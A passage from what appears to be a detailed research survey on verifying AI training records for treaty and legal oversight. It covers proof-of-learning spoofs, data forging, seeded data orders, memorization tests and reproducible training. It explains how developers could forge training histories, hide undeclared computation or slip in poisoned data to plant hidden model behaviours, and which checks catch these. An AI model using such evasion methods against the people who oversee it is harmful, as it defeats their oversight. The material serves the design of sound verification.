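Jin and colleagues calculated the chances of catching different kinds of cheating in a small fine-tuning job on Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open language model. They divide the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few steps. A customer who checks 5 percent of the blocks has a 99 percent chance of catching a provider who skipped half the training. If the provider corrupted a tenth of the training examples, checking 20 percent of the blocks at random gives a 36 percent chance. Checking 10 percent of the blocks that take in data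 raises the chance to 98 percent, because corrupted examples have to enter there. If the provider changes a tenth of the weights in one step, a customer who checks half of all blocks has a 50 percent chance of catching it. A cheating provider's best strategy is to put all the changes into as few blocks as possible.

Nguyen and colleagues tested random checks on real training runs, drawing ten segments from each. When a tenth of the run was false, at most 35 percent of the false records should have passed according to the formula. The actual share was between 31 and 49 percent, depending on the type of model, and the excess was almost entirely due to chance in which segments were drawn. When half the run was false, none passed. A verifier would need to check 29 segments to catch 95 percent of runs that are one-tenth false. A developer who tampered with just one segment, perhaps to plant a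 hidden behaviour, would face only a 1.5 to 12 percent chance of detection.

Liu and Sharma prove a bound of the same form for a final checkpoint that did not come from the training. Each additional value the verifier samples after the full commitment reduces the chance of missing the deception by the same factor, apart from a negligible chance that someone breaks the commitment.

Spot checks depend on when the verifier draws the segments. *SciCheck* has the developer commit to one epoch at a time, and the verifier then draws segments from that epoch. Once the verifier has made all ten draws, the developer knows that nobody will check the remaining epochs and can safely fake them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest giving each segment an independent chance of selection. AFTUNE's customers can also begin checking before training ends, but Jin and colleagues recommend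 waiting because the pattern of early checks may help a provider guess later ones.

*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) measures how much error a producer can hide when a check is revealed too early, using hardware benchmarks instead of training. The verifier tests a large matrix multiplication with a random set of numbers called a probe. If the producer doesn't know the probe, it can hide an error of at most 0.1 percent in 16-bit arithmetic or 0.5 percent in 8-bit arithmetic. These limits are the tolerance, and the paper calls the tolerance and the attack surface "one quantity". When the producer knew the probe in advance, a result with an error half its own size passed.

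### Repairs since the spoofs

Several groups have since reported that their checks stop the published spoofs. Choi and colleagues said in 2023 that their combination of checks addressed every attack then in the proof-of-learning literature. They re-run only a few segments of the training but apply quicker tests to every segment, such as plotting how far the weights moved and looking for odd jumps in the model's error on test data. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) reports that its mechanism prevents the spoofs of both Zhang's and Fang's teams. Checking 50 of 1,000 epochs took 6.1 percent of the training time, and the only cheaters who sometimes passed had done part of the training.

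A 2024 review by Reuel and colleagues still listed proof-of-learning that can withstand deliberate attacks as an open problem. In October 2024, Chang, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that the weakness in schemes based on re-running training "has not been fixed yet".

Chang and colleagues also broke a later scheme that checked six statistical properties of the checkpoints instead of re-running training, so the developer could keep its data private. When the checkpoints were five epochs apart, a forged record matched an honest one on five of the properties. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, was supposed to be smaller in honest records, but it was 0.021 in the honest record and 0.019 in the forged one.

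In their replacement, the verifier tries to recover information about the training data from the checkpoints by constructing a small set of artificial images that would lead a model along the recorded path. The verifier then trains new models on those images and measures the models' accuracy. A path that came from real training should yield more useful images than an invented one. The researchers tried this on two image datasets and three types of model, with seven forged records made by four known methods. With the largest sets of artificial images, the honest record always produced the highest accuracy, 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best forgery. With smaller sets, a forgery often scored higher. Because the method compares rival records, it suits an ownership dispute in which the real owner takes part, but it would not settle whether a single developer's record is true.

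*PoLO* (2025) replaces re-running with watermarks, which are hidden marks in the model. The developer divides training into stages and adds a watermark at each stage that depends on the previous one. The verifier checks the chain of watermarks and the model's accuracy. The known spoofs don't apply because they all exploit checks that the scheme no longer makes. This conclusion comes from the scheme's design, not from an experiment, and it doesn't rule out new attacks on the watermarks.

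*SciCheck*, from November 2026, combines a relative error with random selection, which addresses both original faults. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on models with at most about 500,000 weights and against one way of faking a run, in which the developer stops training early and repeats the last real checkpoint. They did not test it against records designed to pass re-running, like those Zhang's and Fang's teams had made.

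## Proving that work was done and proving that none was hidden

Proof-of-learning would depend on precedence even if its checks caught every false step. Precedence is the assumption that inventing a valid record for a finished model takes at least as much computation as training it did. It protects a model's owner against a thief who claims to have trained it, but offers much less protection against a developer who did train the model and wants to hide part of what went into it, as a state breaking a treaty would.

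### The thief and the treaty violator

| | Thief | Treaty violator |
|---|---|---|
| Trained the model? | No | Yes |
| Starts with | The finished weights, perhaps the data | Everything, including the true record |
| Wants | A cheap history of work it never did | A false history that leaves out data or computation |
| Will spend | Less than the training cost | Possibly several times the training cost |
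| Who can contradict it | The real owner | Perhaps nobody |

Precedence sets a minimum on the work behind a valid record, which guards against a thief who exaggerates how much work they did. An inspector enforcing a limit needs a maximum, because a violator understates their work.

Shavit (2023) distinguishes proving that work was done from proving that none was hidden. The paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes monitoring large training runs through the chips they use. It considers a cheater who knows the true training transcript and may be willing to pay double the original cost to avoid detection.

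For example, suppose a treaty sets a limit of 10²⁶ operations. A state trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ and wants to declare 9 × 10²⁵. It can forge a valid, shorter history, but doing so takes another 4 × 10²⁶ operations. By the standard of Jia and colleagues, proof-of-learning has not failed, because forging the history took more work than training the model. But it took only a third more, and the state has hidden its violation.

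Most later schemes are still designed to stop a thief. *PoLO*, the watermarking scheme, assumes a forger who has all the checkpoints, but counts a forgery as a success only if it takes less computation than honest training. Chang and colleagues observe that an attacker with unlimited resources could always succeed by searching through every possible record, but they set this case aside because a thief would do better to train the model honestly. No state could carry out that search either, but a state might be able to use more computation on a forgery than honest training takes.

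A treaty therefore needs a stronger guarantee. Shavit's version requires that no method can turn the true transcript into a false one that would pass verification in less than some time F. F should be as large as possible, preferably much longer than the original training time. Shavit left the search for a provably secure method to future work.

Choi and colleagues call a similar condition uniqueness. Even with a great deal of time, the prover must not be able to find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that otherwise two valid records can contradict each other about which examples the model learned from. A court may tolerate that possibility if a thief couldn't afford to produce the second record, but an arms inspector can't tolerate it if a state could.

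### The cost assumption in symbols

Fang and colleagues stated precedence formally. Let D be the training data and W the finished weights. F now stands for any method that takes D and W and produces a valid history ending in W, while P is such a history from honest training. If C is the cost of a history, precedence requires

average C(F(D, W)) ≥ average C(P)

for every possible F. The formula compares averages because chance affects training. A shortcut is a method that achieves

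average C(F(D, W)) < c × average C(P)

for some c below one. With c = 0.1, a thief could get a valid history for less than a tenth of the cost of training. The spoofs that passed the 2021 check do not qualify, because they contained false steps.

Proving precedence means ruling out every possible shortcut, which is difficult because of a gap in the theory of how neural networks learn. In some simple models, such as linear regression with enough data, the training error forms a single bowl, so every run that continues to the bottom ends at the same weights, wherever it started. Choi and colleagues note that uniqueness is impossible for such models, since a developer could alter the data slightly and still reach nearly the same result from a new random start.

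A deep network's error has many separate low points, with many routes to each. Nobody knows whether knowing where one low point is helps a forger find a route to it from a random start that takes little computation. Training a second model to exactly the same weights would amount to transferring everything the first has learned, whereas existing transfer methods mostly reproduce a model's behaviour.

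Fang and colleagues could prove only some properties that a shortcut must have. If honest training runs vary little in how much compute they use, few of their histories can take far less than the average. For instance, if the standard deviation is 10 percent of the average, at most 4 percent of honest histories can take half the average or less. If a forger always produced these unusual histories, a verifier might learn to recognise them. But this reasoning assumes that a given history always takes the same compute to produce, so it doesn't cover a forger who finds a way to produce an ordinary-looking history with less.

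### Looking for a shortcut

The researchers also looked for shortcuts experimentally, using the two image classifiers from the 2021 paper. To see whether a thief could reach the stolen weights by luck, they first trained several copies of each model with the same architecture, data and training method, changing only the starting weights and the batch order.

The finished copies of the smaller model were 71.5 units apart on average, although their weights were only 55.5 units from zero. For the larger model, the figures were 58.1 and 44.6. In both cases, the weight vectors of two copies were about 80 degrees apart, close to the 90 degrees expected of unrelated models. An honest retraining run will not reach the stolen weights by accident, so a forger has to steer the training toward them.

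Fang and colleagues tested whether reordering the training data could steer a model toward the stolen one. They updated the model on one training image at a time and measured whether it moved closer. No image moved it closer, whether the model had random weights or had already trained for 200 epochs on the stolen model's answers. A batch's update is the average of its images' updates, so they concluded that no ordering was likely to work.

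That conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Two updates may each point slightly towards the target and strongly to opposite sides of it. Applied alone, each would take the model further away, but their average would bring it closer because the sideways parts cancel. A successful path might also have to move away from the target before approaching it.

Next, the researchers invented training data. They alternated between adjusting the data to bring the model closer to the stolen one and training the model on that data in the ordinary way. Improving the result of one step often worsened the result of the other.

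A final test let the attacker tamper with the update rule, which the protocol forbids. The attacker took a few ordinary steps, then combined them in whatever proportions brought the model closest to the target. This time the distance to the target fell steadily, but it was still well above zero when the attacker had used as much computation as honest training takes.

The experiment stopped at that point because a thief would gain nothing by continuing. A state violating a treaty might well continue, and it would also have the true intermediate checkpoints to aim for. None of these tests gave the attacker those checkpoints or more compute than the original training used, so they provide hardly any evidence about what a state could do.

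Even against thieves, failed forgeries are limited evidence that a scheme is secure. They show that several natural methods do not work on two small classifiers, and they provide a benchmark for anyone claiming a shortcut, but they do not establish the minimum work an untried method would require. The forgeries that Jia's team tried also failed, but Zhang's team later found some that passed the check. Fang and colleagues believe that no shortcut currently exists for deep networks, but acknowledge that advances in learning theory could produce one.

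### What a date can settle

An owner can avoid much of this uncertainty by publishing a dated commitment to the record and the finished weights before anyone can steal them. If a thief later produces a record ending in the same weights, it will have a later date, however easy it was to forge, and a court can see who came first without relying on a theorem about training. Fang and colleagues recommend this remedy because it blocks both copied records and new forgeries that end in the exact stolen weights.

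The date on a commitment shows only that the record existed by then, not when the training took place or whether the record is true. A state could train a model in secret for six months, spend three more inventing a training history, and publish the history's fingerprint as if the run were about to begin, and there would be no rival owner with an earlier date to contradict it.

Shavit therefore has the developer commit to its data and settings at the start of training, while the chips save fingerprints of the weights at random moments during it. When the developer commits, it doesn't yet know what those weights will be, so it cannot choose a false plan that leads to them. Without the chips' fingerprints, the developer could train the model first and make its commitment afterwards, when it already knew the result. The method fits poorly with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns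 from its own attempts at a task, because much of the data doesn't exist at the start.

Liu and Sharma address the dishonest trainer more directly. Their system adds a signed entry to the record at every update. Each entry depends on the one before, and the verifier holds the starting weights. They prove a limit on the chance that the trainer can slip undeclared updates into the record. The proof relies on a trusted component to create the entries. In the practical version, this component is a deliberately obscured program on the trainer's own machines, and they assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for a leaderboard of research results, but a state's intelligence service would have far more skill and motive to break the program.

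### A trained model declared as a random start

Suppose a developer takes a model already trained with 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations and trains it for another 9 × 10²⁵. The developer declares only the second stage of training and claims that it began from random weights. Every training step in the record is real, and only the stated starting point is false.

The 2021 test of the starting weights would catch a crude attempt at cheating, but it accepts some starting points that a dishonest developer chose for convenience. Choi and colleagues replace it with an exact check, in which the verifier repeats the developer's calculation of the starting weights. The developer computes a seed from the fingerprints of its data and a 32-bit number of its choice, and a public formula turns the seed into the weights. The 32-bit number allows about 4.3 billion starting points for each dataset, and there is practically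 no chance that a trained model is one of them.

The developer would then have to construct a sequence of real training steps that leads from a permitted start to the trained model. The thief faces the same problem, but the developer has the true training record and a larger budget.

Choi and colleagues sketch a reason why this should be extremely hard. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ orderings. Neither random starting weights nor training makes any ordering more likely than another, so a new run is no more likely to end at the developer's model than at any reordered copy. If most copies are far apart, trying one seed after another is hopeless, but the researchers admit that this condition does not hold for every network. Their argument also assumes that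 the data stays fixed. Changing the data would change the seed and therefore the starting weights, which makes it difficult to steer a run towards the developer's model, but nobody has proved that it is impossible.

The developer might instead split a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations into four declared runs of 7.5 × 10²⁵, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from a seed. Applied strictly, the rule would also forbid ordinary fine-tuning of existing models. A more workable rule would accept a trained starting point only with its own record, as Jia and colleagues proposed, and would add up the computation across the whole chain of runs.

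A developer could also start from permitted weights and train a new model on a hidden model's answers. As when a rival imitates a model, the declared starting weights, data and training steps would all be genuine, but the record would omit the computation used to produce the hidden model.

### A true record of part of the work

Now suppose the developer starts from a permitted seed, saves a checkpoint after 9 × 10²⁵ operations and continues training to 3 × 10²⁶. It gives the inspector the complete, accurate record up to that checkpoint and claims that training stopped there.

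The verifier could re-run every declared step on a machine with no noise and find nothing wrong. Precedence doesn't help either, because the developer forged no history. To expose the lie, the verifier needs the later weights from another source, such as a product the developer has released. The verifier could then catch the mismatch with Liu and Sharma's check that a given final model appears in the record. But a state that kept the larger model to itself would never submit those weights for checking.

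The same gap lets a company carry out a separate training run in secret. Shavit encourages companies to publish fingerprints of their training transcripts, but notes that this would not prove they trained no other models. Ruling out other runs requires an account of what the available chips were doing, which a record of a single model cannot provide.

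## Can a training record prove which data was used?

A training record can list the wrong data even when its checkpoints are genuine. Suppose a developer trained a model on photographs, one of which it had no right to use. The developer can hide this by data forging, which means keeping the true checkpoints in the record but replacing each batch that contained the photograph with another that would have moved the weights in almost the same way. A verifier who re-runs those steps ends up close to the recorded checkpoints and may accept the record. Unlike someone who stole a model, the developer doesn't have to invent a series of checkpoints, because the model really did pass through the recorded ones.

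Forging is possible because a training step uses only the average gradient of its batch. If the developer swaps one example with gradient g for another with gradient g′, in a batch of b examples, the weights after the step shift by

(η ÷ b) × ‖g − g′‖

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01 and a batch of 1,000, the shift is a hundred-thousandth of the difference between the two gradients. A substitute with a similar gradient makes it smaller still. The relative tolerance that Fang and colleagues proposed against spoofs gives little protection here. With α = 1 it allows an error almost as long as the step itself, and swapping one example in a thousand usually changes the step by much less than that.

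### Claims to have deleted a record, or never to have used it

The problem first came up in privacy law. European law gives people a right to have their data deleted, and a developer may then have to make a model "unlearn" what it learned from that data. The surest way is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, but this is expensive, so a developer might only pretend to have done it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a proof-of-learning record of the supposed retraining would expose the pretence. Three of its four authors had helped design proof-of-learning.

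Their forger finds each step that used the unwanted example, draws random batches from the rest of the data, and keeps the batch whose update comes closest to the original. Trying 200 batches takes 200 gradient computations per forged step. The researchers tested this on LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, with MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps differed from the recorded checkpoints by about 10⁻⁶. When the forger could draw on only 1,000 images, the error was still below 10⁻⁴. Batch size affected the error much more than the number of images to choose from.

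Thudi and colleagues also proved that forging always becomes possible with large enough batches. Let σ² measure how much the update varies from one example to another. The chance that a batch's update lies further than ε from the average update is at most

σ² ÷ (b × ε²)

As b grows, any two batches from the same source have increasingly similar averages, so either can replace the other. But the guarantee is weak at realistic batch sizes. If σ is 0.01, guaranteeing 99 percent success at ε = 10⁻⁶ requires batches of ten billion examples. The experiments did far better than the guarantee, presumably because a trained digit classifier has small gradients.

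The paper concludes that neither the finished weights nor the training record can prove that a developer left particular data out. A developer can show at most that it carried out a particular procedure under outside scrutiny.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) used the same method to answer accusations that a model was trained on a particular example. A membership inference test guesses whether it was, usually by checking if the model does unusually well on that example. The accused developer replies with a forged training record that omits the example. The researchers forged such records for LeNet-5 on MNIST and for two networks with 1.5 and 5.75 million weights on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using batches of 100. Training on the forged batches produced a slightly different final model, and they counted a forgery as valid if the membership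 test gave the same verdict on both models. By that standard, they could deny using at least 98.8 percent of the MNIST examples and 87.8 percent of the CIFAR-10 ones.

The method fails for examples unlike anything else in the dataset, because no substitute has a similar gradient. Kong and colleagues proved this for a simple linear classifier trained on one example at a time. The method also fails if the accuser knows exactly how many examples the developer used, because the forged dataset has one fewer.

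They argue that an accuser can't rely on a membership test in court, because a forged record is enough to raise reasonable doubt. This argument depends on the accuser carrying the burden of proof. A verifier would also check whether each forged step is as close to its checkpoint as an honest one would be, but their standard for a valid forgery doesn't require this.

### Comparing forged updates with hardware noise

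*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* measures both the forging error and the noise from repeating the same training step. The researchers trained four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, re-ran every step ten times, and recorded the largest error. In 32-bit arithmetic, the noise never exceeded about 10⁻⁶, and for LeNet on MNIST it was about 10⁻⁸. Thudi's team had reported a forging error of 10⁻⁶ for a model similar to LeNet, which is about a hundred times too large to pass as noise.

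The number format affected the noise considerably, while model size and batch size had little effect. Developers often train with 16-bit formats because they are faster. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores only a few digits of each number, the noise reached 7 × 10⁻⁵ for LeNet and 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest model. The table compares the forging errors with the noise.

| What the forger replaces | Number format | Forging error compared with noise |
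|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | 32-bit, or the more precise 16-bit format | At least 10,000 times larger |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times larger |
| One example in 2,000 | 32-bit | From 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| One example in 100 | bfloat16 | From about equal to 10 times larger |

The range in the third row is wide because the difficulty of replacing an example depends on how well the model has learned it. Once a model handles an example well, that example's gradient is tiny, and any other well-learned example can replace it. Early in training, gradients are large and good substitutes are hard to find. A forger has to replace the example every time it was used, so a run of 20 epochs requires 20 successful forgeries, some of them early in training.

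The paper concludes that existing forgeries can't fool an informed verifier. The evidence is strong for whole batches but much weaker for single examples in bfloat16, where some forgeries were already as close as honest steps.

The verifier also has to know how much noise to expect, which depends on the developer's hardware. Suppose it measures 10⁻⁸ on its own graphics processor and makes that the tolerance. In the experiments, an honest LeNet record from a different model of processor was off by as much as 10⁻⁶, so the verifier would reject it. If the verifier raises the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ to accept such records, it also accepts errors of the size that Thudi's team reported.

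Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) avoid the choice in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* by allowing no error. They give conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced exactly the same step, and these conditions are quick to check on an actual checkpoint. Every checkpoint they sampled met them, including some that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. Baluta has presented the test as a way for courts to settle disputes over copyrighted training data.

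Zero tolerance is workable if the verifier can use the developer's hardware, software and random seeds. The re-evaluation got an error of exactly zero when it repeated steps on the same machine with software settings that fix the order of the arithmetic. The same settings left an error of 10⁻⁶ between two different processors.

Baluta and colleagues add that small errors grow during training until the final models are noticeably different. A verifier who replayed the forged batches from the first step to the last would therefore catch the forger. But a proof-of-learning verifier starts each segment from the recorded checkpoint, so the errors don't have time to build up and this check wouldn't work.

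### Perfect substitutes and how rare they are

All of these forgers searched through existing data. One who invents data might match a gradient exactly, and then no tolerance would help. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* works out when this is possible for simple networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. With a batch of one example, it never is. With larger batches, let d be the number of input values per example and d₁ the number of neurons in the first layer. If

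d × b > d₁ × (d + b)

then infinitely many other batches give exactly the same gradient, because the forger has more values to adjust than equations to satisfy. Take 32 MNIST images of 784 pixels each and a first layer of 8 neurons. The left side is 25,088 and the right side 6,528, and the researchers did construct such a batch, with an error of about 10⁻⁷.

Image files store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the forged pixels may have other values, which a verifier would reject. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a substitute batch made only of valid images, and the researchers conjecture that none exists even for very simple models. The existence proof also does not apply when the first layer has as many neurons as there are inputs, because no batch size then satisfies the inequality.

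Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask how much of the space of possible data would serve a forger at all. They consider every example whose gradient lies within ε of the one to be matched, and show that under mild conditions the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where r is roughly the number of directions in which the data can change without much effect on the gradient. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance makes the bound smaller by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Someone who drew examples at random would practically never hit one that worked.

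Dixit and colleagues infer that forgers would have to use odd-looking data, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests. This inference is less certain, because a forger who can compute gradients will search for a substitute instead of drawing at random, and searching can sometimes find a small target easily. Large datasets also contain near-copies of the same photograph or text, which look ordinary and have almost identical gradients.

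The results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams treated the tolerance differently. Thudi's team held it fixed and let the batch grow, Dixit's team let it shrink, and Baluta's team set it to zero. Together, the results suggest that forging is easiest when batches are large, numerical precision is low and the hidden example is ordinary. It would therefore be harder for a person to find out whether a company used one particular photograph. Hiding a whole category of data, such as manuals on writing malicious software, is more difficult because the developer must replace many examples per batch with others that don't resemble them. When forgers replaced whole batches, the errors were much larger than the noise. But these experiments used models with fewer than six million weights, and the results may not carry over to large language models.

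### Tying the order of training to the data

A verifier can make forging much harder by taking away the developer's choice of batches. Choi and colleagues built this into what they call proof-of-training-data, which must meet two conditions. Uniqueness rules out a second valid dataset for the same weights, and faithfulness means the verifier can tell when the declared training could not have produced the recorded checkpoints.

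For uniqueness they rely on the seed that also fixes the starting weights. The developer computes it as

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here H is the fingerprint function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of training data, r is the developer's 32-bit number, and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The developer must train on the data in the order given by a public formula applied to s.

If the developer swaps out one photograph after training, the new photograph's fingerprint is different, which changes the seed and therefore the order of all the data. The checkpoints come from a run that followed the old order, so they won't match the new one. The developer could find a substitute dataset that gives the old order only by guessing, and the number of possible orders is astronomical. It also can't design data to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it must settle on the data before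 it knows what the weights will be when each piece is used. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that someone might invent data that pushes the weights the same way whatever their values, though nobody has a method for this now.

The seed does not protect against a lie that the developer plans in advance. The developer can leave the photograph out of the declared dataset, compute the seed from the remaining data, train in the required order, and add the photograph to one of the batches. The declared data and order still match, and the record omits only the photograph.

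The scheme also requires the dataset to exist before training. A developer who receives data in large instalments can compute a new seed for each one, but reinforcement learning is as big an obstacle here as it is for Shavit's method.

### Testing what a model has just learned

The verifier still has to check that the developer trained on the declared data in the declared order. Re-running every segment would take too much computation, so Choi and colleagues looked for a test that only requires running the model. They found one in a side effect of training, which is that a model does slightly better on data it has just seen than on similar data it has never seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define memorization as

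M(d, W) = average error on held-out data − error on d

The held-out data comes from the end of the order that the seed produced, so the developer can't pick it. The verifier then looks at how memorization changed between two neighbouring checkpoints:

Δ = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

For example, over one segment the average error on held-out text might fall from 3.40 to 3.38, while the error on text from that segment falls from 3.40 to 3.33. Memorization, the gap between the two errors, then rises from 0 to 0.05. If the developer had never trained on the segment's text, memorization should have stayed near zero.

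The main experiments used the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. The researchers trained it for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorization of each segment was highest at the next checkpoint and then faded gradually. When they compared the checkpoints with a false data order, the pattern disappeared.

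They found the same effect in Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, which had published the exact order of the models' training data. They tested models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is small.

A further test estimates how much of a segment the developer skipped. The verifier picks a low percentile p, say the bottom 10 percent of memorization changes among held-out examples, and calculates

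λ = share of the segment's examples in that range ÷ share of held-out examples in that range

Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, because the model was trained on neither. If the developer skipped a fraction κ of the segment, the share of the segment's examples in any range is at least κ times the share of held-out examples there, so λ ≥ κ. For example, if only 1 percent of the segment's examples fall in the range that holds 10 percent of the held-out ones, the developer skipped at most a tenth of the segment. A high λ doesn't prove that anything is missing, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to re-run.

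### Lies that the tests catch and lies that they miss

Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of false record on GPT-2. In one, the checkpoints switched from one training run to another after the ninth. The weights changed abruptly, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of data from before the switch. In another, the forger filled the gap with mixtures of two real checkpoints, chosen so that the error on held-out data improved smoothly. Checking 1 percent of the data was enough to show that those mixtures had not memorized the data they had supposedly just been trained on. The test for skipped data reliably separated honest segments from ones in which the developer had left out as little as 5 percent of the data.

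Undeclared additions are a bigger problem, since the verifier can't test for memorization of text it has never been given. In the GPT-2 experiments, the memorization test showed no difference between honest segments and ones with undeclared data. Large additions to a single segment, either 5 percent computer code or 50 percent more web text, still moved the weights unusually far, and re-running the segment exposed the difference. But a developer can hide the unusual movement by skipping some declared data at the same time. If the developer spreads the additions over much of the run, a few random re-runs should include an altered segment, but a modest addition to a few segments would probably go undetected.

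The tests therefore can't show that a developer left out one copyrighted book or didn't plant a hidden behaviour with a few poisoned examples. Someone could also make a small direct edit to the weights, or disguise a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

The new tests need little computation by comparison. If the verifier samples 1 percent of the data, they take about 1.3 percent of the computation used for training, which covers about four forward passes over the sample. Re-running suspicious segments takes additional computation and requires hardware that can reproduce the developer's steps to within the tolerance.

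The claim that these methods defeat every published attack on proof-of-learning rests partly on argument rather than experiment. Choi and colleagues did not run the spoofs that use convenient starting weights or altered images, because the seed should make them impossible. In the published version, they explain that their methods are not provably robust because the theory of deep learning can't yet rule out every possible cheat. They tested larger models than the designers of proof-of-learning had, but a new attack could defeat their methods too.

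### Letting chance choose the batches without revealing the data

All this assumes that the verifier is allowed to see the training data, the weights and the code. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a sealed computing cluster that both sides trust. The developer would hand over only fingerprints beforehand. The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof of training, which shows that a committed model came from a committed dataset without revealing either.

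Such a proof does not by itself prevent data forging. It shows that the developer did the arithmetic correctly on certain batches, but a forger does that too, on batches it has chosen for its own purposes. Thudi's team had already warned that proving the computation would not be enough without some control over where the data came from. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to add that control when a developer must retrain without someone's data. It chooses the batches with a verifiable random function, a cryptographic tool whose results look random and come with a proof that nobody tampered with them. The developer must use whichever batch the function picks, so it can't search for one that imitates the deleted data.

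Random selection doesn't help when the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted item, because any batch that includes the copy will teach the model almost the same thing. Wang and colleagues therefore have the developer prove, again without revealing the data, how similar each example's update is to the deleted item's, so that the data's owner can spot suspiciously close matches. A close match doesn't establish bad faith, because someone else may have legitimately contributed the same photograph. In that case, the developer can truthfully say that it deleted one person's file even though the model is still learning from the same content.

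## Re-running training with the noise removed

Spoofs and forged batches both rely on the verifier's tolerance for small differences between the recorded weights and a re-run. If a re-run always reproduced the recorded weights exactly, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero. Several groups have built training software that makes this possible, though it usually runs more slowly.

### Why two runs of the same code differ

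Computers keep only a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

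Training involves sums of thousands of numbers, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among many parallel units. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that types of GPU differ in core count and memory speed, so they split the work differently and add in a different order. Three types of GPU produced different trained models from the same code and random seed, even with the software's determinism settings switched on. Random numbers can differ too, and one older GPU produced different numbers from the others when drawing more than 40,960 at once from the same seed.

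*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic program gives the same result every time on the same machine, while a reproducible one, in the paper's strict sense, gives the same result to the last bit on different kinds of hardware. A verifier with the developer's type of chip and software needs only determinism, but one who has to use whatever computers are available needs reproducibility.

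Either property would stop the spoofs that used tiny steps, because without a tolerance the re-run must match the claimed result bit for bit, however small the step. A forger could still claim steps so small that rounding leaves the weights unchanged. These would re-run perfectly, but they would never lead from a random start to a stolen model.

Exact matching also lets the parties compare 32-byte fingerprints instead of whole checkpoints. But it leaves honest developers no margin for hardware faults. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes how such faults can silently corrupt a long training run. A corrupted step would fail an exact check.

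### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava's team lets the chips produce different results, then removes the differences by rounding. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds the result of each layer to 32 bits. The order of addition affects only the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, so the rounded results usually match.

Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. If one GPU computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, and the two runs then diverge. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a midpoint, and an auditor repeating the run copies those choices. The log marks all other values for normal rounding.

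The researchers trained a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned the 117-million-weight GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The trainer and the auditor ended with identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The main overhead is storing the log. Even after compression, it took up more than 90 megabytes per step for ResNet-50, or about 7 terabytes for a run of 100 epochs. The auditor needed only about 25 of the roughly 456 million choices logged per step, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones.

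The auditor repeats the whole run, so this method doesn't save the verifier any computation, but it lets a judge settle a dispute without repeating the run again. The trainer and auditor each arrange the fingerprints of their checkpoints in a tree, where every fingerprint covers the two below it and the top one covers the entire run. If the top fingerprints differ, the parties follow the mismatch down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints this takes ten rounds, and the judge then needs to examine only one short stretch of training. The judge can penalise either side, so an auditor can't make a false accusation without risking a penalty.

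The scheme gives the trainer one new opportunity to cheat. A trainer who knows the auditor's GPU type can find the values close to a midpoint and choose which way to round them. With n such choices, the trainer can pick from up to 2ⁿ final models. All of them come from the declared data and settings, and they probably differ very little. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, changing the GPU type moved the final weights by a distance of 1.1, compared with 133 for changing the order of the data. They think it unlikely that a trainer could plant a chosen behaviour this way, but leave the question open.

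### Fixing the order of every sum

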